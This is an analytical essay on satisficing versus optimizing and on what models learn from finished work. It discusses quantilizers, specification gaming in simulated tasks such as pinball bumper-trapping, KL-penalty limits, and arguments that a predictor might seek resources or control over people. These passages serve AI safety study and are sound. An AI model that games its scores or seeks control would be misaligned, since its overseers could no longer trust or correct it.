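Rapaport, Pautet and colleagues (2025), in *Altered Histories in Version Control System Repositories*, compared successive archived copies of 111 million public code repositories, which store a project's files and their history. In 1.22 million repositories, or 1.1 per cent, commits present in an earlier copy were missing from a later one. About 38 per cent of the alterations were on pull-request branches, which contributors often tidy before asking maintainers to merge them. Another 11 per cent were on main branches, which are supposed to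 be stable.

The 1.1 per cent rate is a minimum, because Rapaport and colleagues could detect a change only if the archive had copied the repository before it happened. Programmers often clean up a history on their own computers before sharing it, and no archive can record those changes. The rate was higher for popular projects, at 3.3 per cent among those with at least 1,000 stars (GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark) compared with 0.3 per cent among those with one star or none. This need not mean that programmers tidy more when they have an audience, since busy projects offer more opportunities to rewrite something. Rapaport and colleagues warn that researchers who study repositories may be looking at sanitized data.

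The objection is weaker for remarks that people post as they work. Kandpal and colleagues took their GitHub threads from an archive that does not record later edits, so each comment appears as its author first posted it. If someone wrote "I've spent three days on this and I'm giving up" and deleted the line an hour later, the collection could still contain it.

For a system that is supposed to learn when people stop, a record made at the time is more useful than one made afterwards, because it reflects only what the person knew when deciding. The researchers who told Franco and colleagues why they had never written up a study already knew that nothing had come of it, and may have found a better reason in hindsight than they had when they stopped. Flaubert's letter to Sand has the opposite weakness, because he could not have known when he wrote it that he would later reverse his decision.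 Programmers usually write code comments along with the shortcut, whereas most memoirs and many limitations sections are written later.

Even a text with no revision history can show that its writers settled for an imperfect result. The misspelling "wierd" that remained in Hibernate's code is weak evidence of settling, because the programmer may never have noticed it. An acknowledged open question is stronger evidence. Lozhkov and colleagues trained models in three sizes and found that the middle one did worse for its size than the other two. They published this result while stating that they did not know the cause.

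## Can a finished text show whether its author settled or kept optimizing?

Some authors admit in print that they settled. Most finished texts contain no such admission, so a reader has only the quality of the work to judge by. High quality does not show that the author kept improving the text after others would have stopped, because an author who settles can release work that is just as good.

Suppose graders can score any draft between 0 and 1, and each of an author's drafts is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, whatever her earlier drafts scored. A satisficer with an aspiration level of 0.8 releases the first draft that scores at least 0.8. Each draft has a one in five chance of doing so, so she writes five on average. Her released work is spread evenly between 0.8 and 1 and averages 0.9. A maximizer who always writes nine drafts and releases the best also averages 0.9, because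 the best of n such drafts averages n/(n + 1).

The maximizer usually writes more drafts, nine compared with the satisficer's average of five. But there is a 13 per cent chance (0.8^9) that the satisficer's first nine drafts all fall short of her standard. She then starts a tenth, whereas the maximizer would have released the best of the nine. A satisficer who refuses to lower her standard can therefore be more persistent than a maximizer.

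### If the reader knows how drafts vary

The two authors have the same average but not the same spread.

| Quality of released work | Satisficer | Maximizer |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | 0% | 13.4% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 50% | 25.3% |
| 0.9 to 1 | 50% | 61.3% |

The maximizer releases more excellent work than the satisficer, but also more mediocre work, because she stops after nine drafts even when all of them are poor. A reader who knows how the drafts vary, and that the author is one of these two, can therefore rule out the satisficer after seeing a single text that scores below 0.8. A higher score is much less informative, and even a nearly perfect one favours the maximizer by less than two to one. With more texts, the reader can be more confident. The maximizer has less than a 5 per cent chance of releasing 21 texts in a row that all score at least 0.8, so such a run is good reason to think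 that the author is the satisficer.

The test also requires accurate grading and a fixed aspiration level. If graders are sometimes wrong by 0.05, some of the satisficer's work will appear to fall below 0.8, and the sharp cutoff that identified her will look gradual.

### If the reader has only the finished texts

Readers don't usually know how an author's drafts vary, and without that knowledge the test fails completely.

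Let H(x) be the share of an author's released texts that score x or less, and F(x) the same share for her drafts. If she writes n drafts and releases the best, the released text scores x or less only when all n drafts do. This happens with probability F(x)^n, so H = F^n and F = H^(1/n). Since H rises from 0 to 1, H^(1/n) does too, which makes it a possible distribution of draft scores. Any finished record therefore fits an author who keeps the best of two, nine or ninety drafts, provided that her typical draft is bad enough.

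For the maximizer in the example, H(x) = x^9. Each author in this table would release work with exactly that distribution.

| Drafts per text | Average quality of a draft | Average quality of released work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 90 | 0.09 | 0.90 |

The first author is very good and never rewrites anything, while the last writes terrible drafts and revises them with extreme persistence. A reader could not tell the two apart however many of their finished texts they read, and a model trained only on those texts has no more information than the reader.

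A satisficer's released work also doesn't show how many drafts she rejected. Suppose a share p of an author's drafts are acceptable to her, and those drafts have the distribution H. If she releases the first acceptable one, she writes 1/p drafts on average, but her released work has the distribution H whatever p is. The rejected drafts only have to be worse than anything she released. The satisficer's record, with its even spread from 0.8 to 1, would look the same if she had rejected four drafts for each one she kept, four hundred, or none.

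The satisficer's record could even come from someone who keeps the best of nine drafts. Those drafts would all have to score above 0.8 and average 0.82, with half of them between 0.8 and 0.8004. Hardly anyone writes like that, so a sensible reader would find this explanation far-fetched. But she would be relying on knowledge about drafting that she must have learned from something other than these finished texts.

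Even knowing how drafts vary is not enough to distinguish a satisficer from an optimizer if the satisficer's aspiration level changes from one text to the next. Suppose drafts are again equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and her level for each text, a, is random with density 72a^7(1 − a), which averages 0.8. Given a, her released text is equally likely to fall anywhere from a to 1, so its density there is 1/(1 − a). Multiplying the two densities and integrating over all levels below x gives 9x^8, which is also the density for the best of nine drafts.

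If the second-best of the maximizer's nine drafts is worth a, the best is equally likely to fall anywhere between a and 1, just like the text that a satisficer with aspiration level a would release. So if a satisficer's aspiration level varies as the second-best of nine drafts does, the quality of her finished texts will have exactly the same distribution as the maximizer's. This satisficer will also write nine drafts per text on average. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi placed the aspiration level between the best and second-best options to turn satisficing into optimizing. Here, a similar placement makes satisficer and maximizer impossible to distinguish by their finished texts.

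### The same problem in economics

Economists met this difficulty when they tried to test Simon's theory on people's final choices, such as what they bought. According to lecture slides from Columbia University, if a satisficer always looks through the options in the same order, her choices also fit the theory that she maximizes. If the order can change, satisficing fits any choices, because one can assume that every option was good enough and that she took the first one she saw. Caplin and Dean (2011), in *Search, choice, and revealed preference*, therefore proposed recording how a person's provisional choice changes while she is still thinking. A finished text is a final choice, and its drafts are the provisional ones.

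In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) made a similar complaint about market data. People generally buy less of something when its price rises, and economists had cited this as support for the theory that consumers maximize. But Gary Becker had pointed out that many other ways of choosing, including irrational ones, produce the same result, because a higher price reduces what people can afford. Simon knew of no market data that only a maximizing theory could explain.

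### When each draft has a cost

Now suppose the reader can watch the author at work and sees that she always stops at the first draft that scores at least 0.8. She may still be optimizing rather than settling. The discussion so far has ignored the time each draft takes, which she could use for something else.

Let each draft cost the equivalent of 0.02 in quality. If her best draft so far is worth a, another one helps only if its value x is greater than a, and then the gain is x − a. Averaged over all possible drafts, the expected gain is (1 − a)²/2. She should write another while this exceeds the cost c, and stop when

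(1 − a)²/2 = c.

With c = 0.02, (1 − a)² is 0.04, so a is 0.8. Stopping at the first draft worth at least 0.8 therefore maximizes quality minus effort, and this is what the satisficer does. Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011) prove a more general result in *Search and Satisficing*. When a searcher knows how the options vary and each takes the same effort to examine, the best rule is to stop at the first option that reaches a fixed level, which doesn't depend on how many options remain.

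The satisficer's work averages 0.9, and subtracting 0.1 for her five drafts leaves 0.8. The author who always writes nine drafts ends up with only 0.72. The best fixed number of drafts is six, which still leaves only about 0.74. A stricter author who held out for 0.9 would release better work, averaging 0.95, but she would need ten drafts on average and end up with 0.75. So once we deduct for drafts, the author we called a satisficer is the one maximizing, rather than the author we called a maximizer.

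We can also work backwards from any fixed level below 1 to a cost per draft that would make it optimal. A level of 0.9 is optimal if a draft costs 0.005, and a level of 0.99, which takes a hundred drafts on average, is optimal if a draft costs 0.00005. An observer who doesn't know the cost can therefore describe nearly any degree of persistence as an optimal response to it.

A falling standard doesn't show whether an author settled or kept optimizing, although it is central to Simon's account. Caplin and colleagues' theorem also covers searches in which later finds may arrive too late to use. Suppose the author has to do the work of the next draft either way, but has only an even chance of being able to use it. The best level at which to stop then falls from 0.8 to about 0.72, and if the chance is one in four, it falls to 0.6. The essay writer who wanted a nine on Monday and took a seven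 on Friday may have lowered her standard because her drafts disappointed her, or because it was a sensible response to a deadline.

### Do people work out when to stop?

Simon knew that one could describe satisficing as optimizing with costs, as with the well-informed house seller in his 1955 paper. In his Nobel lecture he allowed that a person whose aspiration level adapts to experience might, in the long run, make the same choices as an optimizer who took search costs into account. But he thought economists who treated search this way had "poured the search theory back into the old bottle of classical utility maximization".

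Simon objected that people can't do the calculation. To arrive at 0.8, the author would need to know how good her unwritten drafts are likely to be, and what an evening of her time is worth in units of essay quality. Simon had come across the problem in the 1930s, when he studied public playgrounds in Milwaukee. Two officials shared the budget and kept disagreeing about how to split it between maintenance and supervising children's play. According to his textbooks, they should have compared what an extra dollar would achieve in each use. Simon concluded that they didn't because nobody had a measure of what either kind of spending produced.

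A defender of the optimizing account can reply that this doesn't matter. Milton Friedman argued that a theory should be judged by whether it predicts well enough for the purpose at hand, however unrealistic its assumptions. If the author always stops at 0.8, both accounts predict her next text equally well. Simon answered that the two accounts also make different predictions about how people decide, which researchers can observe directly.

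Caplin, Dean and Martin ran an experiment that recorded people's choices while they were still searching. Students at New York University chose among 10, 20 or 40 sums of money, each written as a string of additions and subtractions, so working out an option's value took effort. In the main version, 76 students could change their selection whenever they liked, and their payment depended on what they had selected at a random moment. They therefore had a reason to switch as soon as they found a better option, and their selections gave the experimenters a running record of what each student had found and passed over.

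Most students searched as Simon described, and a fixed stopping level accounted for about 86 per cent of their decisions to stop or continue when the sums were easy and 78 per cent when they were hard. Like an optimizer's, their levels were lower for hard sums, which took more effort to examine. But the levels also rose with the number of options, from $9.54 with ten easy sums to $15.54 with forty, although the best level doesn't depend on that number. Because the payment moment was random, the best level also fell during each round, but Caplin and colleagues found no evidence that the students' levels did.

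They suggest that the students were using a rule of thumb that works tolerably well in many situations, which was Simon's view. The estimates assume that everyone facing the same kind of problem had the same average level, so they describe the group better than they describe any one student. Still, the students seem to have adjusted their standards in a roughly sensible direction without calculating them. To find this out, the experimenters needed to know what the students had passed over and to vary the difficulty of the task, neither of which is possible with only finished essays.

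### Why behaviour does not reveal the goal

The author who stops at 0.8 illustrates a more general problem, which Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) set out mathematically in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. The paper concerns inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring what a person wants from what she does, so that a machine can pursue the same thing. Most of these methods assume that people choose optimally, apart from some random error. Armstrong and Mindermann asked what an observer can infer without such an assumption.

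They divide an agent into a reward function R and a planner p. R measures how much the agent values each action in each situation. The planner turns R into behaviour, and contains all her skill, laziness and bias. Her policy π is what she does in every situation, so π = p(R). The observer sees π and wants to recover R.

Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner would produce that policy from that reward function. The one-line proof uses a planner that produces the policy whatever the reward. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any goal. The author who always stops at 0.8 may want any text worth at least 0.8 and take the first she gets. She may want the highest quality after allowing for the effort of drafting, and calculate perfectly. She may want the best text she could possibly write, but wrongly expect every further draft to exhaust her. She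 may even want to write badly and fail to do so.

The last of these is silly, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help us reject it. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Any such program must contain enough information to produce the author's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a program for the behaviour itself. Some absurd explanations are barely longer than that minimum, such as that she values nothing and simply has these habits, or that she values doing whatever she does. A realistic account of her goals and biases is longer because it must specify more. Reversing both her goal and her way of choosing, so that she wants the opposite and fails to get it, makes the account hardly any longer.

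This second argument is less secure than the theorem. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the realistic account is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann claim only that their result should hold for reasonable languages, and they concede that nobody has settled which languages count as reasonable.

Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the agent's whole policy, so more observation would not solve the problem. The observer needs what they call normative assumptions, which do not come from observation. They point out that people often agree about who is behaving irrationally, so people must share some of these assumptions. Most of us would assume that the author prefers a better text to a worse one, which rules out the idea that she wants to write badly. To decide whether she is settling or weighing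 quality against her time, we would need a further assumption about how much she values that time.

To learn what an author wanted from a finished text, a reader must therefore work out first how the author wrote it and then what the author was trying to achieve. A process trace can help with the first step, but the second still requires added assumptions. Persistent optimization, as defined at the start, depends mainly on how the text was written, so one can count and compare the attempts a person and a machine make without deciding what goal either had.

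### What a reader would need to see

The number of drafts is the most obvious thing to record. The maximizer writes nine for every text, while the satisficer with a fixed level of 0.8 writes one for a fifth of her texts and more than nine for 13 per cent. The reader needs the number for each text, because the satisficer with the varying level also averages nine over many texts.

Rejected drafts are more revealing. A satisficer always releases her last draft, because she stops as soon as one is good enough. The maximizer releases her last draft only one time in nine. In 56 per cent of cases she rejects a draft worth at least 0.8, which a satisficer with that threshold would never do. *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data* (Dean, 2017) lists the corresponding tests for shoppers. Unless they have looked at everything, satisficers should choose the last option they examined,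 and the value of the best option so far should predict whether they keep looking.

Such tests have given different answers when applied to real records in different settings. In *Testing Models of Consumer Search Using Data on Web Browsing and Purchasing*, De los Santos, Hortaçsu and Wildenbeest found that the prices online shoppers had seen did not affect whether they kept searching, and that some shoppers went back to options they had seen earlier. Both findings count against a stopping level and suggest that shoppers look at a set number of options and take the best, like the author with nine drafts. In *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure*, Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked people's eyes as they chose under time pressure and found a stopping rule that mixed features of satisficing and optimal search.

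The test is harder to apply to writers because they usually revise one text instead of starting afresh. Nearly all of them release the latest version, so doing so is weak evidence that an author was satisficing. It is more useful to know whether the quality she had reached predicts when she stopped.

Changes in the aspiration level are the hardest to recover. If an author is satisficing, each rejected draft shows that her level was above that draft's quality at the time, and the accepted draft shows that her level had fallen to that draft's quality or lower. A reader with all five of the essay writer's versions could infer that she wanted more than a six until near the end, but not that she had once wanted a nine. The reader could learn that only if someone had asked her before each draft what she would accept, or if she had written it down.

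Even then, the reader would not know whether she had calculated her level from the effort a draft takes. An experimenter could find out more by changing that effort. If it fell from 0.02 to 0.005, the optimizer would raise her level from 0.8 to 0.9 at once and write twice as many drafts. Someone whose level reflects a need would have no reason to change it. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi give the example of an animal that must find food about every other day to survive, which sets its level at 0.5 or higher. A writer who needs a pass mark is in a similar position. But Simon's satisficer might also raise her level gradually as she found it easier to produce good drafts, so the experimenter would have to track how quickly the level changed as well as its final value.

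## What does a system learn if it sees only the work that was kept?

A model trained only on finished texts cannot recover how many drafts the writers rejected, but the rejections still affect what it learns. The satisficer described earlier writes drafts whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and releases the first one worth at least 0.8. Her released essays average 0.9, and she writes an average of five drafts for each. A model that imitates those essays perfectly will also average 0.9, but will write only one draft each time.

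A model trained on work selected for quality benefits from the writer's persistence without becoming persistent itself. But removing abandoned projects from the record can teach a model to carry on where people would have given up.

### Imitating the best fifth

AI safety researchers call a system like this essay writer a quantilizer. It picks at random from the best fraction q of the options in some distribution, such as the things people would ordinarily do. Jessica Taylor proposed it as a safer alternative to a maximizer, according to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where she worked. A maximizer can do great damage if its instructions leave something out. The announcement gives the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer that chose among the better strategies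 of ordinary traders would be much less likely to do anything so extreme.

One way to build a quantilizer is to collect examples of people doing a task, rank them by score and train a system to imitate only the best. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tests systems of this kind. Finished texts don't need to be ranked, because their writers have already rejected the weaker drafts. The author in our example releases only drafts worth at least 0.8, which are the top 20 per cent of her drafts, so a perfect imitator of her released work is exactly a quantilizer with q = 0.2.

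MIRI describes quantilization as a formal version of satisficing, but quantilization differs from giving an agent a threshold to reach. An agent that must deliver an essay that scores 0.8 might write ten thousand drafts to be sure of success, or build a maximizer to write it. A quantilizer is unlikely to do either, because it picks from the things people do, and people rarely do these.

The model also works differently from the author. Suppose the next topic is so hard that no draft scores above 0.7. The author would keep writing drafts until she lowered her standard, while the model would write one essay and stop, however poor the result. Training on the essays she kept gives the model a fixed amount of benefit from her selection, but it doesn't search through drafts of its own when someone asks it for an essay.

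### How far released work is from ordinary drafts

Taylor proved a limit on the harm that a quantilizer can do. Let D(a) be the share of ordinary drafts that consist of a particular text a, and Q(a) the share of the quantilizer's output. Discarding the worst 80 per cent of drafts makes each remaining one five times as common, and in general

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Suppose a text can do some harm that the graders overlook. If the harm is never negative, its average under Q is at most 1/q times its average under D, which is five times here. For example, suppose one draft in a thousand contains an invented quotation and no grader notices that it is invented. If invented quotations don't affect the score, one released essay in a thousand will contain one. If they impress the graders so much that every such draft scores above 0.8, the rate rises to the maximum of five in a thousand.

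The author who writes nine drafts and releases the best also averages 0.9, but her very best drafts are almost nine times as common among her released essays as among all her drafts, so the limit on hidden harm is nine times instead of five. On average, though, her released work is closer to ordinary drafts than the satisficer's is. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the natural logarithm of Q(a)/D(a) over the released work and is expressed in nats. It is ln 5 ≈ 1.61 nats for the satisficer, whose ratio is always 5, and ln 9 − 8/9 ≈ 1.31 nats for the best of nine.

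| Released work | Average quality | Highest ratio to ordinary drafts | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any draft | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| First draft worth at least 0.8 | 0.90 | 5 | 1.61 nats |
| Best of nine drafts | 0.90 | 9 | 1.31 nats |

For someone worried about rare disasters, the highest ratio matters more than the average. Taylor also showed that no strategy with the same limit on that ratio has a higher expected score than a quantilizer. If the limit is five, for example, an author who keeps the best of a fixed number of drafts can write only five, and her released work averages 0.83, compared with 0.9 for a quantilizer.

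These distances are small. In bits, 1.61 nats is 2.3, slightly more information than the answers to two yes-or-no questions. But the example allows only one choice per essay, and real authors also choose between versions of a sentence or paragraph. If an author wrote five versions of each of ten paragraphs and kept the best of each, the highest ratio for the whole essay would be 5^10, or nearly ten million, and the average distance would be 8.1 nats. Taylor found a related weakness in quantilizers, which behave poorly in repeated games. These repeated choices may put a finished text much further from a first draft than the table suggests, although a model that imitates the text still doesn't have to revise anything.

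### When the limit does not hold

Taylor's limit depends on the assumption that whatever the graders overlook can only make a text worse. Carey considered the case where it can also make a text better. Low-scoring drafts might then have hidden merits that offset hidden faults in the high-scoring ones. All the drafts together would do no harm on average, but selecting the high-scoring ones would discard the merits and keep the faults, which could be of any size. Carey proved that if the overlooked part can be arbitrarily good or bad, only imitating everything people do comes with a guarantee. A model trained on finished work lacks that guarantee because it imitates only what people chose to keep.

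Carey also tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In one, a car between two hills was supposed to reach a finish line, but the score rewarded it for being far to the right. In another, a hopping robot was supposed to move forward but earned points for leaning forward. In the third, a pinball game, a player could collect points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as cheating.

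Systems trained to maximize the score exploited its flaws in all three tasks. The quantilizers, which imitated the highest-scoring human attempts, did better than the maximizers by the true measure of success, but seldom better than a system that imitated all the human attempts. The only clear improvement over plain imitation came from a quantilizer that copied just the top 1 per cent of attempts in the hopping task. The quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation in the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task to which the theoretical guarantee applied. This is possibly because selection leaves less to learn from, and Carey had only 380 recorded pinball games to begin with. Results from such simple games are weak evidence about language models, but they illustrate that a system can learn from selected work without behaving like a maximizer.

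### What makes the selection grow

Selection compounds if people select from the model's own output and retrain it. Suppose a model has learned to write essays like those of the author who releases the best of nine, so that a share x^9 of its essays score x or less. Someone asks it for nine essays on each topic, keeps the best and retrains the model on those. The share scoring x or less becomes (x^9)^9, or x^81. After two rounds of selection, counting the author's, the model's essays score like the best of 81 ordinary drafts. A third round raises that to the best of 729.

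Applying the satisficer's standard again has no such effect. Every essay by a model that imitates her already scores at least 0.8, so none are rejected the second time. The result would be different if the standard rose each round to admit only the top fifth of the model's current essays, much as Simon's choosers raise their aspiration level when good options are easy to find. The standard would rise from 0.8 to 0.96 and then to 0.992.

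| Rounds of selection | Average quality, best of nine | Average quality, fixed level of 0.8 | Average quality, top fifth of current essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 0.988 | 0.900 | 0.980 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.900 | 0.996 |

The gains in quality soon become tiny, but the risk from overlooked faults keeps growing. Suppose again that one ordinary draft in a thousand contains an invented quotation, and that graders prefer such drafts to all others. The share of essays with an invented quotation, among those selected as the best of nine, would be 0.9 per cent after one round, 7.8 per cent after two and 52 per cent after three. With the fixed level of 0.8, it would stay at 0.5 per cent.

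All this assumes that the model imitates its training examples perfectly. A perfect imitator could write only what some ordinary draft contained, so repeated selection would only make rare drafts common. Real models make mistakes, and selection can favour the mistakes that happen to score well. Reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts can also apply selection many times.

Developers often try to limit how far such training moves a model by penalizing its average distance from the base model, using the same measure as for the essays. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, argue that this does not reliably control a capable system if the base model is only a prediction of what a trusted person would do, because the system can stay close to that prediction and still act unlike the person.

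After three rounds, the model in this example still writes one essay and stops. The people who ran the selection did the searching between rounds of training.

### When only finished projects survive

Keeping only finished projects can affect a model's behaviour more directly. Suppose a project has ten stages and people have a 10 per cent chance of abandoning it at each. They finish it with probability 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. In 1,000 such projects, people decide about 6,513 times whether to carry on, and they give up about 651 times. If only the records of finished projects are kept, about 349 projects remain, containing about 3,487 decisions, all of them to carry on. A system that imitates these records learns never to give up, so it finishes every project it starts, while people finish about a third of theirs.

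This is the strongest form of the claim that finished records make a system persistent, because the system's conduct changes as well as the quality of its work. Yet the selection is milder than either author's selection of drafts. Each finished project is 2.9 times as common in the reduced record as in the full one, and the average distance from human behaviour is 1.05 nats. A system can therefore be close to human behaviour overall and still differ greatly in one part of it.

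The difference can be much larger than a factor of 2.9 on longer tasks. People with the same 10 per cent chance of quitting at each stage would finish a hundred-stage project about once in 38,000 attempts. A system that had learned to carry on at every stage, and applied this rule to the longer project, would finish it whenever that was possible and might never stop if it was not.

People usually quit for a reason. Suppose each stage has a 20 per cent chance of a setback, and people abandon the project after half of all setbacks. The chance of quitting at each stage is still 10 per cent. The finished projects contain about 1.1 setbacks each, all of which the workers got past. A system trained on them would learn that setbacks happen at 11 per cent of stages instead of 20 and that people always carry on after one, so it would persist after setbacks more often than people do.

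Other kinds of trouble never appear in finished projects. If a flaw in the plan makes success impossible, everyone who finds it eventually gives up, and none of their records survive. The system then has no example of how to respond to such a flaw. The records alone don't determine whether it will carry on, as it has learned to do after other setbacks, or do something else.

Every finished project in the record ends after its tenth stage, so the system does see examples of stopping, and a good imitator will stop there too. It learns not to give up early, but it doesn't learn to keep polishing a project that people would have considered complete. Persistent optimization, as defined at the start, means neither giving up nor settling. Selecting for completed projects affects only whether the system gives up, unless the record also leaves out the point at which people settled.

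### The stages have to be in the record

All of this depends on the record showing the stages of the work. A system trained only on a project's final report has no decisions to imitate. Predicting the next word in a novel's ninth chapter does not involve choosing whether to write that chapter, because the training text always supplies the next word until the book ends. A model can learn from such texts how long novels are and how they end.

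The pull requests in The Stack v2 and the keystroke logs of Le and colleagues show work in progress, but only for work that succeeded. Replacing finished texts with records like these could therefore make persistence worse.

Keeping a few failures only partly corrects the problem. Suppose people finish 35 per cent of their ten-stage projects, and a collection contains all the finished projects but only one in ten of the abandoned ones. About 84 per cent of the projects in the collection are then finished, so a perfect imitator would finish about 84 per cent of its own. For the imitator to match people's habits, the collection would need to contain finished and abandoned projects in their real proportions, or its makers would have to give the abandoned ones extra weight in training.

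### Can prediction be harder than writing?

When the record contains only the result, a model has to produce in one pass what may have taken the author many stages. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, used this to argue more broadly in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text can be harder than writing it, so a system trained to predict human text need not stop improving when it becomes as intelligent as the people who wrote it.

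One of his examples is a list in which each entry gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. Anyone can write an entry by multiplying, say, 101 by 103 and putting the answer, 10,403, in front. But to predict what comes after 10,403, a reader has to factor it, and with large enough primes, no known method makes this feasible on ordinary computers. The product comes first in the text, although the writer started with the primes. Scientific papers present the same difficulty when they report results that the researchers could not have predicted before running the experiment.

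Yudkowsky also mentioned text "that people crafted over hours or days". A person can spend an hour writing rap battle verses, while training rewards a model for predicting each word after a fixed, fairly small number of computing steps. The author's rejected drafts thus make the model's task harder, because it has to reach the standard of the final version but can't work through the earlier ones.

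Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to mistakes. Predicting a person's error requires knowing that person well enough to anticipate it, which isn't necessary for making the error. He compared the predictor to an actress who can play an error-prone character without being error-prone herself. He concluded that predicting human text is different from being human and harder, so it would be surprising if a system that did it well thought as people do.

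Several readers replied that one can't infer much about what a given system learns from the difficulty of the task. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, agreed that such systems would think in very unhuman ways and could eventually become much smarter than people. But he compared the argument to a game of rock, paper, scissors in which players see an encrypted version of the opponent's move in advance. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, which may be harder than proving Fermat's last theorem, but a player can win a third of the time without breaking it.

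Jan Kulveit, another researcher, made a similar point about limited resources. Human brains also predict what they will sense next, and there is no upper limit to how well this can be done, yet people do not become arbitrarily good at it. He thought that it would often be easiest to predict someone's systematic errors by copying the process that produces them, and that trying to predict their random errors would usually waste effort. If Kulveit is right, a predictor with limited resources may well pick up people's habits, including the habit of settling, wherever the text contains enough evidence of them.

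The commenter titotal argued that an advanced language model trained only on games between human chess players would become very good at predicting how Magnus Carlsen would play, but would lose to Stockfish, a program designed to win. Tom Shlomi replied that this depends on how the text is arranged. If each record names the winner before listing the moves, a user could ask a good enough predictor for a game that White wins, and it might play better than any human.

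Shlomi's suggestion can also be applied to the essay example. If every essay in the training data began with its score, a user could ask for one worth 0.99, and the model would imitate the top-scoring essays instead of the whole range. The amount of selection would then depend on the request, but the model would still write only one essay each time. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, group agents that aim at a stated score with quantilizers, as designs that do not maximize.

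A later reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* objected that its title makes a claim about what these systems are, while its argument only shows what they are trained to do. The reviewer added that the question mattered little in practice by 2024, since developers were also using synthetic data and human feedback. That is a fair point about the abilities of current products, but we still have to ask what prediction alone would produce to find out what finished texts contribute to their behaviour.

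The most useful reply here is Christiano's distinction between a model that does its most valuable thinking in order to predict what a person would say and one that does that thinking by making the prediction. He suggested comparing a model's direct forecasts of a news story with the forecasts it makes by predicting a person's step-by-step reasoning about the story. If the step-by-step version does better, some of the model's ability comes from copying human reasoning. In that case, it matters a great deal which human steps the training text contains, and whether giving up is among them. A model that had developed its own methods of prediction would depend less on those examples.

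### Why more computation does not create a lasting goal

Even if predicting polished text forces a model to do a lot of hidden work, the amount of work doesn't settle whether the model is persistent. Persistence depends on what a system does after a result, especially a bad one. A model might consider several endings for an essay before it produces the essay's first word. This would be a kind of search, but it would end with the prediction. Similarly, a program that factors 10,403 by trying one divisor after another does more work than the person who multiplied 101 by 103, but it halts as soon as it finds the answer.

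Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, discuss several arguments that hidden work could nonetheless give an imitator dangerous goals. According to one, which they attribute to Yudkowsky, a good predictor may have to choose what to think about, and the part of the system that makes these choices has the goal of predicting accurately. Most goals are easier to achieve with more resources, so this part might try to get more of them by gaining control over people.

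Cohen and Hutter answer that making one accurate prediction is a very short-term goal. The choices made during the computation have never had any visible effect outside it, so the simplest account is that their consequences end when the computation does. A part of the system that relied on this account would have no reason to influence the world. This makes a lasting goal unlikely in a pure imitator, but doesn't rule one out.

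Another argument is that a model needs some ability to plan in order to predict people, who plan, and that it might use this ability for its own ends. Cohen and Hutter reply that planning requires a goal, a set of available actions and some idea of their effects, and that it produces only a plan. A model that predicts how an obsessive novelist would organize the next five years has worked out her plan without starting to carry it out. They add that the model would be predicting human planning, which is fairly good but also "a bit lazy".

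That last remark is less reassuring for a model trained on finished work, because finished work tends to leave out laziness. Cohen and Hutter's reply to David Krueger has the same problem. Krueger argued that "accomplish X" is a simpler idea than "accomplish X as a human would", so an imitator might learn the simpler one. They object that people's actions are easy to distinguish from optimal ones, and they doubt that anyone could assemble a set of examples containing only optimal actions, since people generally can't recognize them.

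If someone drops the unfinished projects, the rule "carry on until it is finished" will fit the remaining records perfectly, even if nobody involved can recognize an optimal action. The argument that an imitator would seize control of the world still fails, because none of the finished projects involved doing so. But in predicting when people give up, this rule would be both simpler and more accurate on those records than one that allows for quitting. If the training data also includes forum threads in which people give up, the model has to learn where each pattern applies, and a request that resembles the start of a finished project may lead it to imitate the records in which nobody quits.

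## What changes when models are trained on mistakes, corrections and drafts?

If training on finished texts taught a model to keep improving its work, the model would probably notice and fix mistakes in its own answers. Many language models don't, unless their training included examples of mistakes and corrections. Researchers have added such examples to training data, along with records of searches and edits, and reconstructions of what authors might have been thinking. These additions have mostly made models better at revising and retrying, but they include much less about when to give up.

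### Models that let their own mistakes stand

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models correct a mistake in their own answer as readily as the same mistake in someone else's message. In one example, a user asked what 1 + 1 is, and Tsui inserted "The answer is 3" at the start of the model's reply. The model ended its reply without correcting the mistake. When the user's message contained both the question and the wrong answer, the model told the user that 3 was wrong and that the answer was 2. A model that corrects the mistake only in the user's message has the information it needs to correct its own reply but doesn't use it.

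Tsui gave the test to 14 models that anyone can download. All had gone through post-training, but none reasoned at length before answering. The table gives the average share of problems the models answered correctly. For the last column, Tsui added the word "Wait" after the mistake in the model's reply.

| Problems | Mistake in user's message | Mistake in model's reply | Mistake in model's reply, then "Wait" |
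|---|---|---|---|
| 286 trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| 1,313 school maths problems | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| 448 harder maths problems | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Tsui calls the gap a blind spot and measures it as

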